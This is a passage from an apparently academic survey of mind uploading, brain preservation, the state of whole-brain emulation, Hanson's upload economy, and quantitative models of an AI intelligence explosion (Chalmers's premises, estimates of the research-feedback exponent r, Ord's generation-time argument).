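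In his reply, *On the irrationality of mind-uploading* (2012), Agar conceded that a risk of death above zero isn't enough to make uploading irrational. The risk has to be unreasonably large. He argues that it is, because people should take seriously the views of opponents who have equally good evidence and no ulterior motive. He also imagines an all-knowing being who offers philosophers a bet in which they win a small sum of money if their core beliefs are true and die if they are false. Agar is confident that physicalism, the view that everything is physical, is true, but he wouldn't take the bet.

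In *Is mind-uploading existentially risky?* (2014), the last post of his summary on his blog Philosophical Disquisitions, Danaher complains that this bet merely restates the wager in a more general form. The bet's prize is also very small. When *c* is barely above *a*, even a slight risk of death is a reason to refuse, so the example doesn't help with a case where the prize is 40 extra years.

Agar's appeal to disagreement depends on philosophers still arguing about machine consciousness when people decide whether to upload. He allows that a vastly greater intelligence might settle the question, but he expects people to reach that level only after uploading, too late to help them choose. An intelligence explosion among machines could produce such an intelligence sooner, but people would then have to decide whether to trust it. Agar warns that a machine's skill at persuading people that it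 is conscious doesn't prove that it is, just as a subprime lender's sales pitch doesn't prove that borrowers will manage their repayments.

Levy also thinks that Agar overstates the probability that uploading means death. Danaher reports a related argument from Levy, that losing consciousness might not count as death on a modified version of the view that a person is a living organism. Agar found this puzzling, since uploading replaces the organism with a machine. Permanent loss of consciousness would be a good reason to refuse to upload, whether or not it counts as death.

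The most damaging objection is that Agar uses different periods to judge the losses and gains of uploading. He considers what future people who have already conquered ageing could lose, but judges what they could gain by the tastes of people today. In Levy's illustration, which Danaher summarises for IEET, most people would take a certain £1 million over a 1% chance of £150 million, although the gamble is worth £1.5 million on average. Someone who is already a multimillionaire might prefer the gamble. People with long lives and enhanced minds may similarly want further gains that seem pointless now.

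In his 2011 article, Agar answers a similar point about the very rich, using Donald Trump as his example, by saying that nobody can adopt the standpoint of a superintelligent being before becoming one. That is true, but the people Levy has in mind would already be well beyond present-day humans when they chose, and their standpoint is the one that matters. In his 2012 reply, Agar says that a vastly expanded mind might lose its individuality in something like a hive mind, or have values alien to the person who uploaded. Danaher sees some merit in this. He adds that uploading needn't involve such an expansion, but without it an upload may have little that an enhanced biological person lacks.

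Danaher was also puzzled by Agar's insistence that he needs only the claim that escape velocity will *probably* come first. By the time anyone can upload, medicine will either have reached escape velocity or not, so today's forecast won't affect the choice. Danaher is right about the person making that choice. But in his 2011 article, Agar also gives advice on present-day AI research, and he says this advice should give more weight to the more likely order of events, so the forecast is relevant to what people fund now.

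Levy thinks it could make sense to fund uploading research even if nobody yet wants to upload, just as a man in his early fifties might learn bridge because he expects to enjoy it in retirement. Agar answers that the man can foresee a recognizably human retirement, but if he uploaded, the life that followed may be neither human nor his own.

### Brain preservation

Nobody can upload today, but people can pay a company to preserve their brains after death, in the hope that someone will later revive or upload them. *Killed by bad philosophy*, an essay from the Brain Preservation Foundation, imagines people a hundred years from now asking why their grandparents turned this down even though they knew that the pattern of connections between neurons is the seat of the self, and that brain scanning and simulation were "around the corner". The first claim is about personal identity and the second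 is a forecast, so a person can accept either one and reject the other.

Traditional cryonics replaces the blood with a kind of antifreeze and stores the body in liquid nitrogen. Chalmers notes that nobody knows whether this preserves enough information to reactivate or reconstruct a brain. In the 2026 post *Less Dead*, Nectome's founder Aurelia Song argues that it may not, because the antifreeze crushes neurons and the delay after death does further damage. Nectome uses chemical fixative to lock the brain's molecules in place before cooling it, and claims to preserve every synapse. Future Timeline's *Brain cryopreservation takes a notable step forward* (2026) describes a preprint in which researchers preserved the fine structure of a whole pig brain, but cautions that the preprint had not yet passed peer review and that talk of revival is highly speculative.

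For someone who is already dead, the value of refusing is 0, so even a small chance of revival could justify a modest price. Nectome's clients also give up some of their remaining life. The company says that its procedure must begin within twelve minutes of death, so it accepts only terminally ill people who plan the time of their death with medical assistance. (In 2018 its team began preserving an elderly woman's brain two and a half hours after she died, according to MIT Technology Review's *A startup is pitching a mind-uploading service that is 100 percent fatal*.) Ignoring the price, a client who loses three months of life for a chance at 40 more years breaks even if that chance is about 0.6%.

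That chance is the product of several others. The brain has to retain the right information, someone has to store it safely, and future people or machines have to be able and willing to use it. On the first step, Formosa Deportiva's *Afterlife* reports a survey in which the neuroscientist Ariel Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues asked more than 300 American physicians how likely it was that preservation under the right conditions could keep enough information for revival. The median answer was 25.5%. This is weak evidence because few physicians study how the brain stores memories, and it doesn't cover the later steps.

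None of these steps has to happen by a particular date. Tomorrow.bio, another provider, promises to preserve its customers "for however long it takes". Someone who thinks a Singularity will never come can still choose preservation if they expect ordinary science to produce the technology eventually. But they will probably have to wait longer, and waiting is risky. If a storage company has a 1% chance of failing each year, a brain has about a 67% chance of lasting 40 years but only about a 6% chance of lasting until 2300, Chalmers's rough date for simulating human intelligence.

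How far technology has to advance also depends on how well the brain has survived. Researchers have mapped the 139,255 neurons of a fly's brain and more than 200,000 cells in a small region of a mouse's, according to Ámbito's *¿Es posible transferir la mente humana a una computadora para siempre?*, but no one yet knows how to read a memory from a map of connections. Much better versions of these methods might be enough for a well-preserved human brain. Song suggests that a superintelligence might work out the original structure of a badly damaged one, though she doubts that the information is still there. Chalmers hopes for "extraordinary technology" after an intelligence explosion, but even that wouldn't help if the damage has erased what made one brain different from another.

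The premises about identity are separate, and they matter most for what happens after storage. Chalmers compares reactivating the original brain to waking someone from a long coma, so he thinks it natural to say that the person survives. If technicians instead scan the brain and run an upload, the person's survival depends on the arguments about destructive uploading. Technicians might also make several uploads as scanning improves and reactivate the brain later. An optimist could then say that the person survives as all of them, while a pessimist would say that only the reactivated brain is the original person.

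Chalmers points out that people who choose preservation have to think about uploading now, because they can leave instructions. Nectome asks its clients whether they would allow destructive uploading, and suggests conditions such as waiting 100 years or until 1,000 other people have tried it and liked it. A client who thinks uploading is death should forbid it, even if they are certain a Singularity is coming.

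People who leave no preserved brain would have to rely on reconstructive uploading. Chalmers asks whether a reconstruction of Einstein would be Einstein waking from a coma or a copy of him, and better technology wouldn't answer that. Our successors also may not want to reconstruct everyone who ever lived. Chalmers plans to write about uploading in the hope that someone will reconstruct him to prove him wrong. He also considers leaving money in a bank account to pay them, but doubts that today's financial system would still matter after an intelligence explosion.

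## Whether uploading could cause a Singularity, or a Singularity uploading

Most claims about uploading don't logically depend on a Singularity, but uploading could cause a Singularity, or a Singularity could lead to uploading. Emulated brains might do the research that starts an intelligence explosion, or superintelligent machines might work out how to upload people.

The formula for P(U) can't show whether uploading would make a Singularity more likely or the other way round. The made-up figures from earlier imply that the chance of a Singularity is 80% if uploading arrives by the date and 40% if it doesn't. Someone might choose such numbers because they expect superintelligence to invent uploading, or because they expect uploads to invent superintelligence. To decide between these explanations, we need to know which technology is closer and what each would contribute to the other.

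### Emulation as a route to human-level AI

The simplest case for uploading as a cause starts from what Chalmers calls the emulation argument:

1. The human brain is a machine.
2. Before long, people will have the capacity to emulate this machine.
3. If people emulate it, there will be human-level AI.

Chalmers concludes that there will be human-level AI within centuries unless something prevents it. He supports his first premise, that the brain is a machine, by pointing out that every other organ seems to be a system of parts that interact according to physical laws. The second, that we will be able to emulate the brain within that time, relies on the steady progress of biology and the idea that a simulation can follow physical processes as closely as one likes. The third, that such an emulation would be human-level AI, is nearly true by definition because he measures intelligence by behaviour.

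The philosopher J. R. Lucas rejected the first premise. He used Gödel's theorem on the limits of what formal systems can prove to argue that people are more sophisticated than any machine. Roger Penrose and Hubert Dreyfus argued that no computer could emulate human thought. Chalmers replies that human-level AI doesn't have to be a computer in the ordinary sense. Penrose thinks the brain relies on quantum processes that no algorithm can reproduce, but if those processes are physical, engineers could in principle build devices that use them.

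That reply supports the case for AI more than the case for uploading. If Penrose is right, human-level AI remains possible, but nobody could upload to an ordinary computer. Uploading would require a machine that uses the same quantum processes as the brain.

Chalmers thinks the most important remaining objection is that something nonphysical affects how the brain behaves, in a way that no one could emulate. He sees little evidence for this, but doesn't consider the matter settled.

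The argument is meant to show that human-level AI is achievable, whether or not emulation is the first method to succeed. Chalmers also mentions machine learning and artificial evolution, in which programmers vary and select programs over many generations. If either works, a Singularity could happen without anyone emulating a brain.

### From emulations to greater intelligence

Human-level AI isn't enough for a Singularity. Chalmers asks whether the method that produced it is "extendible", meaning that people can easily improve it to get more intelligent systems. Biological reproduction, for example, isn't obviously extendible, because getting better at sex doesn't produce more intelligent children. Brain emulation has the same limitation, because a more accurate emulation is no more intelligent, so reaching a Singularity requires another method.

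He suggests three ways emulations could help people find one. The emulations could run on faster hardware or work in large groups, scientists could modify them, or scientists could study them to learn how thinking works.

Vinge's doubt about the very fast dog doesn't rule out the first of these, because some people can do AI research, which a dog can't do at any speed. If a company emulated a good AI researcher, made 1,000 copies and ran each at 100 times human speed, they would do 100,000 years' worth of research every year. Chalmers notes that the AI researcher Ray Solomonoff had already discussed such a "population explosion" of artificial researchers. It would lead to a Singularity only if the researchers designed something better at AI research than themselves, and if that system could do the same in turn. Even 100,000 years of work might not be enough if each improvement were much harder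 to find than the last.

In the third route, neuroscientists trying to emulate a brain might discover how it learns so efficiently, and AI companies might use the discovery long before anyone could copy a whole brain. Work on uploading would then have helped to cause a Singularity, even if uploading never worked.

### Hanson's upload economy

*If Uploads Come First*, by the economist Robin Hanson (1994), argues that uploads could transform the world without being more intelligent than people. Hanson assumes that designing a mind from scratch is very hard, so computers become powerful enough to run one before anybody knows how to write one. He also assumes that scientists learn to model small parts of the brain, such as cells and synapses, well enough to copy a whole brain without understanding how it works. He compares this to porting a program to a new computer, which a programmer can do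 without understanding the program if they know the language it is written in.

Uploading would affect the economy mainly because uploads can be copied. A child takes decades to raise and train, whereas a copy of a skilled upload can start work immediately. Hanson gives the example of an uploaded contract lawyer. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that contract lawyers earn $100,000 a year and she would consider life worth living on $20,000, including the cost of her hardware. She would agree to more copies of herself as long as the wage stayed above $20,000, and investors would lend the copies money to buy their hardware. Wages in the profession would fall towards $20,000, many human lawyers would lose their jobs, and copies of her would make up a large share of contract lawyers. A few people with her attitude would be enough to start this in any trade.

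Uploads could also run fast. Hanson describes one in a body 7 millimetres tall that moves and thinks about 260 times faster than a human and uses about 16 watts. Billions of them could live in one high-rise building if it had enough power and cooling. Speed would be less useful at first, because most colleagues and machinery would still work at a human pace. In Hanson's later paper on economic growth and machine intelligence, uploads with well-engineered android bodies can do all human physical tasks, so manual jobs would also be at risk.

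Hanson expects total wealth to rise even as wages fall. People who own shares or other capital could stop working and still get richer, while people with only their labour to sell would lose out unless governments taxed uploads and passed on the money. He also expects selection to change what uploads value. The most numerous uploads would be copies of the few people who are willing to work hardest for the least pay and who regard the deletion of a recent copy as little worse than forgetting a party. He developed the scenario in his book *The Age of Em* (2016), where "em" is short for emulation.

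He describes an explosion in population and output, which isn't the same as an intelligence explosion. In his 1994 account, the upload era ends when people build human-level AI at a competitive cost or learn to modify brains substantially. A huge workforce of fast uploads would probably reach that point sooner than ordinary humans would, and his scenario could then lead to a Singularity.

One objection is that economies change slowly. Hal Finney (2004), in the mailing-list post *Robin Hanson: The Next Really Big Enormous Thing*, cited Hanson's own conclusion in another essay that the world economy takes a long time to absorb even very widely useful technologies, such as the computer. Hanson could reply that computers were slow to bring economic benefits because people had to learn how to use them, whereas a copied worker already knows the job. But he also accepts that people learn most jobs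 from colleagues at work, so the objection has some force in the early years.

The main objection is that AI will probably come first. In the mailing-list post *Corporate Uploads Take Over*, Hanson (2000) stated the premise that running an upload must become cheaper than paying a person while human labour is still highly valued, "i.e., before strong AI". Another participant, Robert Bradbury, asked when the hardware would be cheap enough. If AI can already do most jobs by then, employers have little reason to pay for uploads. Hanson acknowledged in 1994 that many AI researchers disagreed with him about how hard AI was. Since then, machine learning has produced systems that write and program, while nobody has yet convincingly emulated a worm. This makes it look unlikely that uploads will come first, though it doesn't refute Hanson's claim about what would happen if they did.

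### Where brain emulation stands

The philosophers Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom set out a research plan for brain emulation in their 2008 roadmap. Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025) reviewed progress since then in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, and they distinguish a simulation, which only has to produce the same outputs as the original, from an emulation, which must also produce them by the same internal causes. A language model trained on someone's diary could imitate that person quite well. If asked about a childhood memory that the diary didn't mention, it would probably make something up, whereas an emulation of the person's brain would either have the memory or not.

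To build an emulation, researchers need a map of how the neurons connect, called a connectome, and they need to know how those neurons behave. The usual way to make the map is to fix a dead brain chemically, cut it into slices tens of nanometres thick, photograph every slice with an electron microscope and trace each neuron from one picture to the next. Behaviour has to come from recordings of living brains. Zanichelli and colleagues' findings for five species look like this:

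| Animal | Neurons | Wiring map | What models reproduce |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roundworm (*C. elegans*) | 300 | Complete, for about ten individuals | Crawling and simple responses to the senses |
| Fruit fly | About 140,000 | Complete for a female brain and a male central nervous system | Responses of circuits for feeding and grooming |
| Larval zebrafish | More than 70,000 recorded in one dataset | Whole brain scanned, with tracing and checking under way | Some eye movements and swimming responses |
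| Mouse | About 70 million | About 0.2% of the brain | Activity in parts of the visual cortex |
| Human | 86 billion | About 0.00007% of the brain | Coarse activity patterns, with estimated wiring |

The worm shows why a complete wiring map isn't enough. Biologists published the first map of its wiring in 1986, and the best current models still cover only part of what a worm does. Researchers have stimulated individual neurons in the worm's head and measured the effect on others, covering 23,433 pairs, and the signals often didn't go where the wiring suggested. Some signals travel as chemicals released outside the synapses, which the map leaves out. No one has recorded more than 90% of any animal's neurons at once, and the most anyone has recorded in the worm is about half.

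The fly models are impressive but have a different limitation. They predict how particular circuits respond when a researcher activates them, but nobody has run a whole fly brain with every neuron at its normal resting activity. Before believing that somebody has "uploaded" an animal, readers could ask whether the model includes nearly all the neurons, learns, and responds correctly to situations its builders didn't fit it to. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, no current model of any species does well on all the features they rated.

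The size of a brain simulation can also be misleading. In one project, researchers simulated 86 billion neurons, as many as a human brain has, on about 14,000 graphics processors. They estimated the connections from brain scans whose smallest unit was a cube 3 millimetres across, so the model didn't reproduce any person's actual wiring. It matched broad patterns of brain activity and took at least 65 seconds to simulate one second. A model like this is useful for testing computers, but it couldn't contain anybody's memories.

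### What a human brain would need

At current speeds, scanning one human brain within a decade would take about 30,000 electron microscopes, or 300,000 microscope-years. In 2023 the Wellcome Trust, a research charity, estimated that imaging a mouse brain would take 20 microscopes about five years, or 100 microscope-years, according to *Building Brains on a Computer* by Max Schons, one of the report's authors. A human brain is roughly 3,000 times larger, so this estimate also suggests about 300,000 microscope-years.

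Checking the computer's tracing is a bigger problem than imaging. The same mouse estimate includes $200–300 million for imaging and another $7–21 billion for people to correct the computer's mistakes. In the largest human sample so far, a cubic millimetre of cortex, experts spent more than 3.5 hours on each neuron they checked, and the first release included only 104 checked cells. At that rate, a whole human brain would take 150 million people a year of full-time work. Better AI has already greatly reduced this work. Zanichelli and colleagues expect the cost of checking to become comparable to that of imaging, at least for volumes of about a cubic millimetre.

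At a resolution of 10 nanometres, the pictures would fill 2 to 2.8 zettabytes, or 2 to 2.8 trillion gigabytes. The best compression methods shrink such data by up to 128 times, which would leave roughly 16 to 22 exabytes. That is still thousands of times the 5.4 petabytes of fast memory in El Capitan, one of the most powerful supercomputers. A coarser scan would need less space but might miss fine connections.

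Nobody knows how much computing power an emulation needs, because nobody knows how much biological detail matters. Sandberg and Bostrom's 2008 estimates ranged from 10^15 to 10^30 operations per second. The supercomputer El Capitan performs about 1.7 × 10^18, which is 1,700 times the low estimate, but the high estimate is almost 600 billion times El Capitan's speed. MIT's McGovern Institute reports that many neuroscientists think whole brain emulation exceeds current computing power. Zanichelli and colleagues calculate that the largest AI clusters could run a human-sized model with five electrical compartments per neuron. Both could be right, because this model omits the brain's chemical modulators and the long-term changes in synapses that store new memories. Without those changes, an uploaded person would be unable to learn anything lasting.

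Even with a perfect map of the brain, researchers would still have to work out how each neuron behaves. They can't record every neuron in a mouse's brain, let alone a human's, because light scatters too much in deep tissue. Their best hope is to study small animals to find rules for how a neuron's shape and molecules determine its behaviour, then apply those rules to larger brains. Some results are encouraging. In one part of the mouse cortex, for example, the size of a synapse predicts its strength. No one knows whether such rules would be accurate enough to preserve a personality.

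The outlook is much better for small brains. The online summary of *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* suggests that researchers may be able to faithfully capture all aspects of a brain with fewer than a million neurons within the decade, for a few hundred million dollars at most. In *How far are we from a human brain simulation*, the Allen Institute expects human brain emulation to take a few decades and calls it a matter of "when, not if".

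### What superintelligent machines could add

Some of these obstacles remain because too little thinking has gone into them, and a superintelligence should help a lot with those. It could trace neurons without people checking its work, determine which biological details matter, and design better microscopes and computer chips. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people in the world work directly on brain emulation, so even AIs only as capable as ordinary researchers could multiply the field's workforce.

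AI doesn't have to be superintelligent to help with uploading. The cost of reconstructing a neuron fell from about $16,500 in the first worm map to about $100 in recent zebrafish projects, partly because software took over much of the tracing. At $100 each, the 86 billion neurons in a human brain would still cost $8.6 trillion. If ordinary progress in AI, without a Singularity, cut that by a factor of a thousand, a rich country could afford it.

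Other obstacles are physical. People or machines would still have to preserve the brain, slice it, image every slice and store the results. Even if better design made the microscopes ten times faster, one brain would take 30,000 microscope-years, so scanning it in a single year would require building 30,000 microscopes. A superintelligence might switch to another method. Expansion microscopy swells the tissue with a gel so that a cheaper light microscope can see small details, and powerful X-rays can image thicker pieces with less slicing. Neither method has mapped a human brain at the level of synapses, but both have room for large improvements.

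Experiments take time as well. To test a model of a mouse, researchers have to stimulate real neurons and watch real mice learn. A cleverer scientist would choose better experiments and need fewer of them, but a memory that takes a mouse a month to form will still take a month. A Singularity would therefore probably shorten the wait for uploading a lot, but not to days.

The importance of a Singularity also depends on the form of uploading. All the scanning described above destroys the brain, and Chalmers would hesitate to undergo this destructive uploading. He trusts gradual uploading more, but it requires devices that can observe and then replace every neuron in a living person. Zanichelli and colleagues think the trade-off between detail and coverage in recording the human brain is fundamental, which would make complete recordings permanently impossible. That is a strong claim about all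 future technology, and a superintelligence might prove it wrong. But no one knows how to build the devices gradual uploading needs, so someone willing to upload only gradually has more reason to hope for a Singularity than someone who would accept a destructive scan.

A Singularity could also happen without leading to uploading. Chalmers observes that an explosion in one ability produces an explosion in another only if the two are correlated. Ability at AI design probably correlates with ability at science, so superintelligent machines could probably develop uploading. They might not do so, however, because people might lose control of them, governments might ban the procedure, or new medicine might make uploading unattractive, as Agar expects.

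### What neuroscientists expect

The best evidence on expert opinion about emulation is a 2025 survey of 312 neuroscientists by Ariel Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues. According to Gizmodo's *This Survey Asked Neuroscientists If Memories Can Be Extracted From the Dead*, the sample included memory specialists and general neuroscientists. The researchers asked how the brain stores long-term memories, whether a preserved brain would retain them, and when emulation would become feasible.

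The post *Neuroscientist survey says P(brain preservation works) is substantial* reports that 70.5% of respondents agreed that the brain maintains long-term memories mainly through the pattern of connections between neurons and the strength of the synapses. They didn't agree on which physical features and what scale of detail are critical. A scan that mapped every connection but left out the molecules at each synapse might therefore omit what makes one memory different from another.

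The median respondent gave about a 40% chance that someone could in theory create an emulation from a preserved brain. This is narrower than the chance that people might one day be able to emulate a human brain, which is how Gizmodo describes it. A respondent might doubt that a dead brain, which captures only a single moment, contains enough information, but still expect emulation to work with recordings from a living brain. The 40% is also not an estimate of the chance that the person would survive.

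Before asking for this probability, the researchers showed respondents published findings on aldehyde-stabilized cryopreservation, which combines chemical fixation with very low temperatures. Andrew McKenzie, one of the researchers, describes it in *How likely is brain preservation to work* as the best-validated technique for preserving the brain's structure. Telling respondents what they are judging is reasonable, but seeing favourable evidence just before the question may have raised their estimates. The estimate also assumes good preservation, which many people who die suddenly won't get.

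The respondents' median dates for emulation were about 2045 for the roundworm, 2065 for the mouse and 2125 for a human. The roundworm date is nearly 60 years after the worm's first wiring map, so the respondents don't think mapping is the last step. The human date is much later than the Allen Institute's estimate of a few decades, and about 40 years after the average 20-year-old American can expect to die.

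These dates deserve some caution because neuroscientists who study memory aren't necessarily experts on how fast microscopes will improve. Their answers may also assume help from AI, so they can't be read as dates for uploading without a Singularity. But the dates do suggest that if human-level AI comes in the next few decades, most of these neuroscientists wouldn't expect uploads to arrive in time to start a Singularity. If there is a causal link at all, superintelligence is more likely to lead to uploading than to result from it.

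### Four possible futures

That link is only a tendency. A Singularity and uploading could happen together, separately or not at all, and each combination is coherent. Hanson's scenario belongs in the lower left cell while the uploads only multiply, but moves to the upper left if they start designing machines that design better machines.

| | People upload | Nobody uploads |
|---|---|---|
| **Singularity** | AI systems take over AI research and soon far surpass people. They learn to predict how neurons behave and design much faster scanners. Factories spend several years building the equipment, and the first people then upload. | AI systems take over AI research and soon far surpass people. Medicine improves so much that few people want to risk their lives on a scan, and governments forbid the procedure to the rest. |
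| **No Singularity** | AI remains a useful tool, but its designers never hand over their work to it. Scientists emulate a mouse this century and a person in the next. Uploads are expensive to run and no cleverer than anyone else. | Progress in AI levels off. Scientists map a mouse's brain but can't work out from the map how its neurons behave, and no government will pay for a human one. |

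## How AI research could speed itself up

In both futures with a Singularity, AI systems take over AI research and soon far surpass people. The argument for this starts from Good's point that a machine better than people at every intellectual activity would also be better at designing machines. Since people designed it, it could design a machine better than itself, which could do the same, and so on.

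Chalmers's own version of the argument has three premises, which he calls equivalence (people will build human-level AI), extension (AI more intelligent than any human will follow) and amplification (superintelligence will follow that). He allows centuries for the first step and decades for each of the others, provided that nothing such as a disaster or a ban prevents them.

Besides the emulation argument, Chalmers supports the equivalence premise with an argument from evolution. Evolution produced human intelligence without planning, so engineers, who can plan, should be able to produce it much faster. Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom found a weakness in this argument. Even if intelligence evolves on very few planets, anyone who wonders about it lives on one of them, so we may learn little from our own existence about how hard it is for intelligence to evolve. Partly for this reason, Chalmers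 gave the evolutionary argument a secondary role in his 2012 reply to critics.

The extension premise requires only that human-level AI be improved once. Programmers can improve almost any program, so a human-level AI built by programming or machine learning should soon have a better successor. The premise would fail if no designer could exceed human intelligence. Chalmers thinks it would be surprising if evolution had only recently come close to such a limit.

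### The proportionality thesis

Amplification is harder to defend because it needs a long chain of improvements. Suppose that superintelligence requires a hundredfold increase in some measure of intelligence, and that each generation of AI is 10% more intelligent than the last. Getting there takes 49 generations, and each has to be able to produce the next 10%. This assumes that increases in intelligence always lead to proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems, which Chalmers calls the "proportionality thesis" and considers the most crucial assumption in the argument. It only has to hold until AI reaches superintelligence.

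Faster design cycles need not lead to much more intelligent machines. If the cycles last 2 years, 1 year, 6 months and so on, infinitely many of them fit into 4 years, as in the strict sense of "Singularity". But the gains might shrink too, with the first generation improving on its designers by 10%, the next improving on that by 5%, the next by 2.5%, and so on. The product 1.1 × 1.05 × 1.025 × … approaches about 1.21, so after 4 years the machines would be only about 21% more intelligent than the original designers.

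In a symposium on Chalmers's article, the computer scientist Drew McDermott objected that a series of shrinking gains would reach a limit. Chalmers answered that he had ruled this out by definition, since he counts a new generation only if its gain meets a fixed minimum. This answers the formal objection but leaves open whether machines would keep making gains of that size. By Chalmers's count, about four of the symposium's 26 contributions endorsed the idea that a Singularity is likely, eleven were sympathetic, three were mildly sceptical and seven were wholeheartedly sceptical. Only three of those seven engaged with his premises in detail.

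His positive case for the thesis is short. He expects a 10% gain in intelligence-related abilities to produce breakthroughs that would make the next gain well over 10%. As an example, he says the fairly small difference between Alan Turing and an average person was enough for Turing to design a computer while the average person designed nothing important.

In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2024) criticizes this example on two grounds. The example comes from a single moment at the start of computing, when the easy discoveries were still available, so it can't show that gains will stay large through many rounds of improvement. It also conflates intelligence with skill at design, since some of Turing's contemporaries were presumably more intelligent than him but couldn't have designed a computer. Both criticisms seem right, so although the example makes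 the thesis easier to imagine, it gives little reason to believe it.

The confusion about intelligence is easier to fix than the lack of evidence, because Chalmers shows that the argument works for any ability that helps a system create successors with more of that ability, such as programming skill.

### A model of the feedback

Later researchers have replaced the thesis with a number that they can try to measure. The number, r, is how many times software capability doubles for each doubling of cumulative research effort, which means all the relevant research done so far. Write A for capability and C for cumulative research, in units that make both equal to 1 at the start. Then

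A = C^r.

If AI does the research, C grows at a rate proportional to A:

dC/dt = kA = kC^r,

where k is a constant that sets the pace.

When r is exactly 1, each doubling of capability takes twice as much research as the one before, because ideas get harder to find. But each doubling also lets the AI do twice as much research in a month. The two effects cancel out, so every doubling takes the same time and growth is exponential.

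When r is 1.2, capability doubles each time cumulative research grows by a factor of 2^(1/1.2), or about 1.78. Each doubling therefore takes 1.78 times as much research as the last, but the AI doing the research works twice as fast, so the doubling takes 1.78/2, or about 0.89, times as long. If the first doubling takes 12 months, the next ones take 10.7 months, 9.5 months and so on, and the total time for all the doublings approaches about 110 months. When r is 0.8, each doubling takes 2.38 times as much research as the last, so it takes about 1.19 times as long.

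| If the first doubling takes 12 months | r = 0.8 | r = 1 | r = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The tenth doubling takes | 57 months | 12 months | 4 months |
| Capability reaches about 1,000 times its starting level after | 25 years | 10 years | 6.3 years |
| It reaches about 1,000,000 times that level after | 164 years | 20 years | 8.3 years |

When r is below 1, progress in this model never stops, but each doubling takes longer than the one before, so there is no explosion. A thousandfold improvement in 25 years would still be remarkable.

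For r = 1.2, the equation makes capability infinite at about month 110, but no real process would get there. By the 80th doubling, the AI would be about a trillion trillion times as capable as at the start, and each doubling would take less than an hour. A company couldn't design, train and test a new model that quickly, and the process would have hit physical limits long before. The equation could still describe the first ten or twenty doublings well, much as exponential growth describes bacteria until they run out of food.

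### Estimates of r

Most of this work concerns a software intelligence explosion, in which better software alone drives progress while computing hardware and human labour stay fixed. Researchers estimate r by comparing how fast software has improved with how fast research effort has grown. They usually measure capability by efficiency, or how little computing power a system needs to reach a given level of performance.

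Karthik Tadepalli (2026), a researcher at GovAI, estimates in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* that efficiency has grown about 2.5-fold a year and research staff at leading AI companies about 2.4-fold. Efficiency has therefore doubled about 1.07 times for each doubling of research effort.

He compares this with earlier estimates from two other research organizations. At Epoch AI, Ege Erdil and colleagues published one in 2024, and Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill published two in 2025. At Forethought, Tom Davidson produced one with Daniel Eth and another with Thomas Houlden, both in 2025.

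| Estimate | Evidence | Central value of r | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil and colleagues | Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
| Davidson and Houlden | Computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
| Eth and Davidson | Several fields | none given | 1–4 |
| Tadepalli | Mainly language models | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |

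Four of the five central values for r are above 1, but four of the six ranges extend well below 1. If the first doubling takes 12 months, a thousandfold improvement would take about 21 years with an r of 0.83, but only about three and a half years with an r of 1.89.

Much of the uncertainty comes from measuring efficiency. One group of researchers compared 231 language models and found that the computing power needed to reach a given performance halved every 8.4 months between 2012 and 2023. Another group retrained old designs with and without particular innovations, and found that most of the gain appeared only in very large models. The gain that didn't depend on size was only 2.6-fold over the whole period. Dividing each result by the same growth in staff gives an r of about 1.15 for the first and about 0.1 for the second.

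The comparison with staff is also imperfect because Tadepalli's staff growth figures begin in late 2022, while his main efficiency figures cover April 2024 to November 2025. Companies also acquired many more computers over those years. If the added computers account for some of the progress, r is too high an estimate of what extra research alone achieved.

If software becomes a thousand times as efficient, a company can run a thousand copies of its AI researcher for the price of one, but that alone doesn't make each copy more intelligent. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2026) calls this a "labour explosion". He regards models of this kind of growth as something of a lower bound, since the copies could also work on making their successors more intelligent. But he doubts that even unlimited computing power would make present-day designs good at everything,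 and he is especially doubtful about tasks where nobody has a clear way to score the answers.

### How long each generation takes

Ord also thinks that the usual equations make infinite growth look too easy. They assume that each tiny improvement in AI immediately speeds up the search for the next. In reality, a company has to design, train and test a system before that system can help build its successor. Ord calls the length of this cycle the generation time.

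He compares it to the feedback between a microphone and a loudspeaker. If they are 30 metres apart, sound takes about a tenth of a second to travel between them, so the volume rises in steps. The steps are too short to notice, and a continuous equation describes the rise well enough. In AI research, the steps could last months or years.

If each generation takes one year and squares capability, from 2 to 4, 16, 256 and 65,536, capability grows faster than any exponential. It still stays finite at every date, because only a finite number of generations fit into any period. For capability to become infinite by some date, growth must meet two conditions. The generation times must shrink fast enough to add up to a finite total, and the gains must not shrink so fast that they also add up to a finite total. Design cycles of 2 years, 1 year, 6 months and so on meet the first condition, but gains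 of 10%, 5%, 2.5% and so on fail the second.

Larger gains in capability can't make up for generation times that shrink too slowly. If successive generations take 1 year, ½ year, ⅓ year, ¼ year and so on, the times shrink towards zero but their sum grows without limit, so capability never becomes infinite, however much larger each gain is than the last.

Ord considers it very unlikely that generation times can fall to zero. An AI can rewrite its own instructions in seconds, but a better way of training models takes months to develop, and a replacement for today's chip-making technology could take decades. He thinks it plausible that progress would speed up as machines replaced people in the research loop, settle into very fast exponential growth once the loop couldn't get any shorter, and then level off as the room for improvement ran out.

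This counts against a Singularity in the strict sense, which Chalmers had already ruled out on physical grounds. It counts much less against an intelligence explosion, which only requires intelligence to rise rapidly over successive generations of AI. Even a constant speed-up could be dramatic. If AI made research ten times faster and progress didn't accelerate further, each year would bring a decade's worth of advances.

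Ord's analysis also makes an explosion harder to detect. If a measure of capability grew by 10% one month, 20% the next and 30% the month after, someone using the standard equation would conclude that it was heading for infinity. A different curve, which stays finite at every date, fits the same three figures. Ord concludes that measurements over a limited period can neither confirm nor rule out infinite growth without strong assumptions about what comes next. An estimate of r above 1 is evidence that growth will accelerate, but only limited evidence. (Ord himself uses r for the exponent in an equation for A. The r used here corresponds to an exponent of 2 − 1/r, so 1.2 becomes about 1.17, and for both numbers the threshold is 1.)

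### Tadepalli's two conditions

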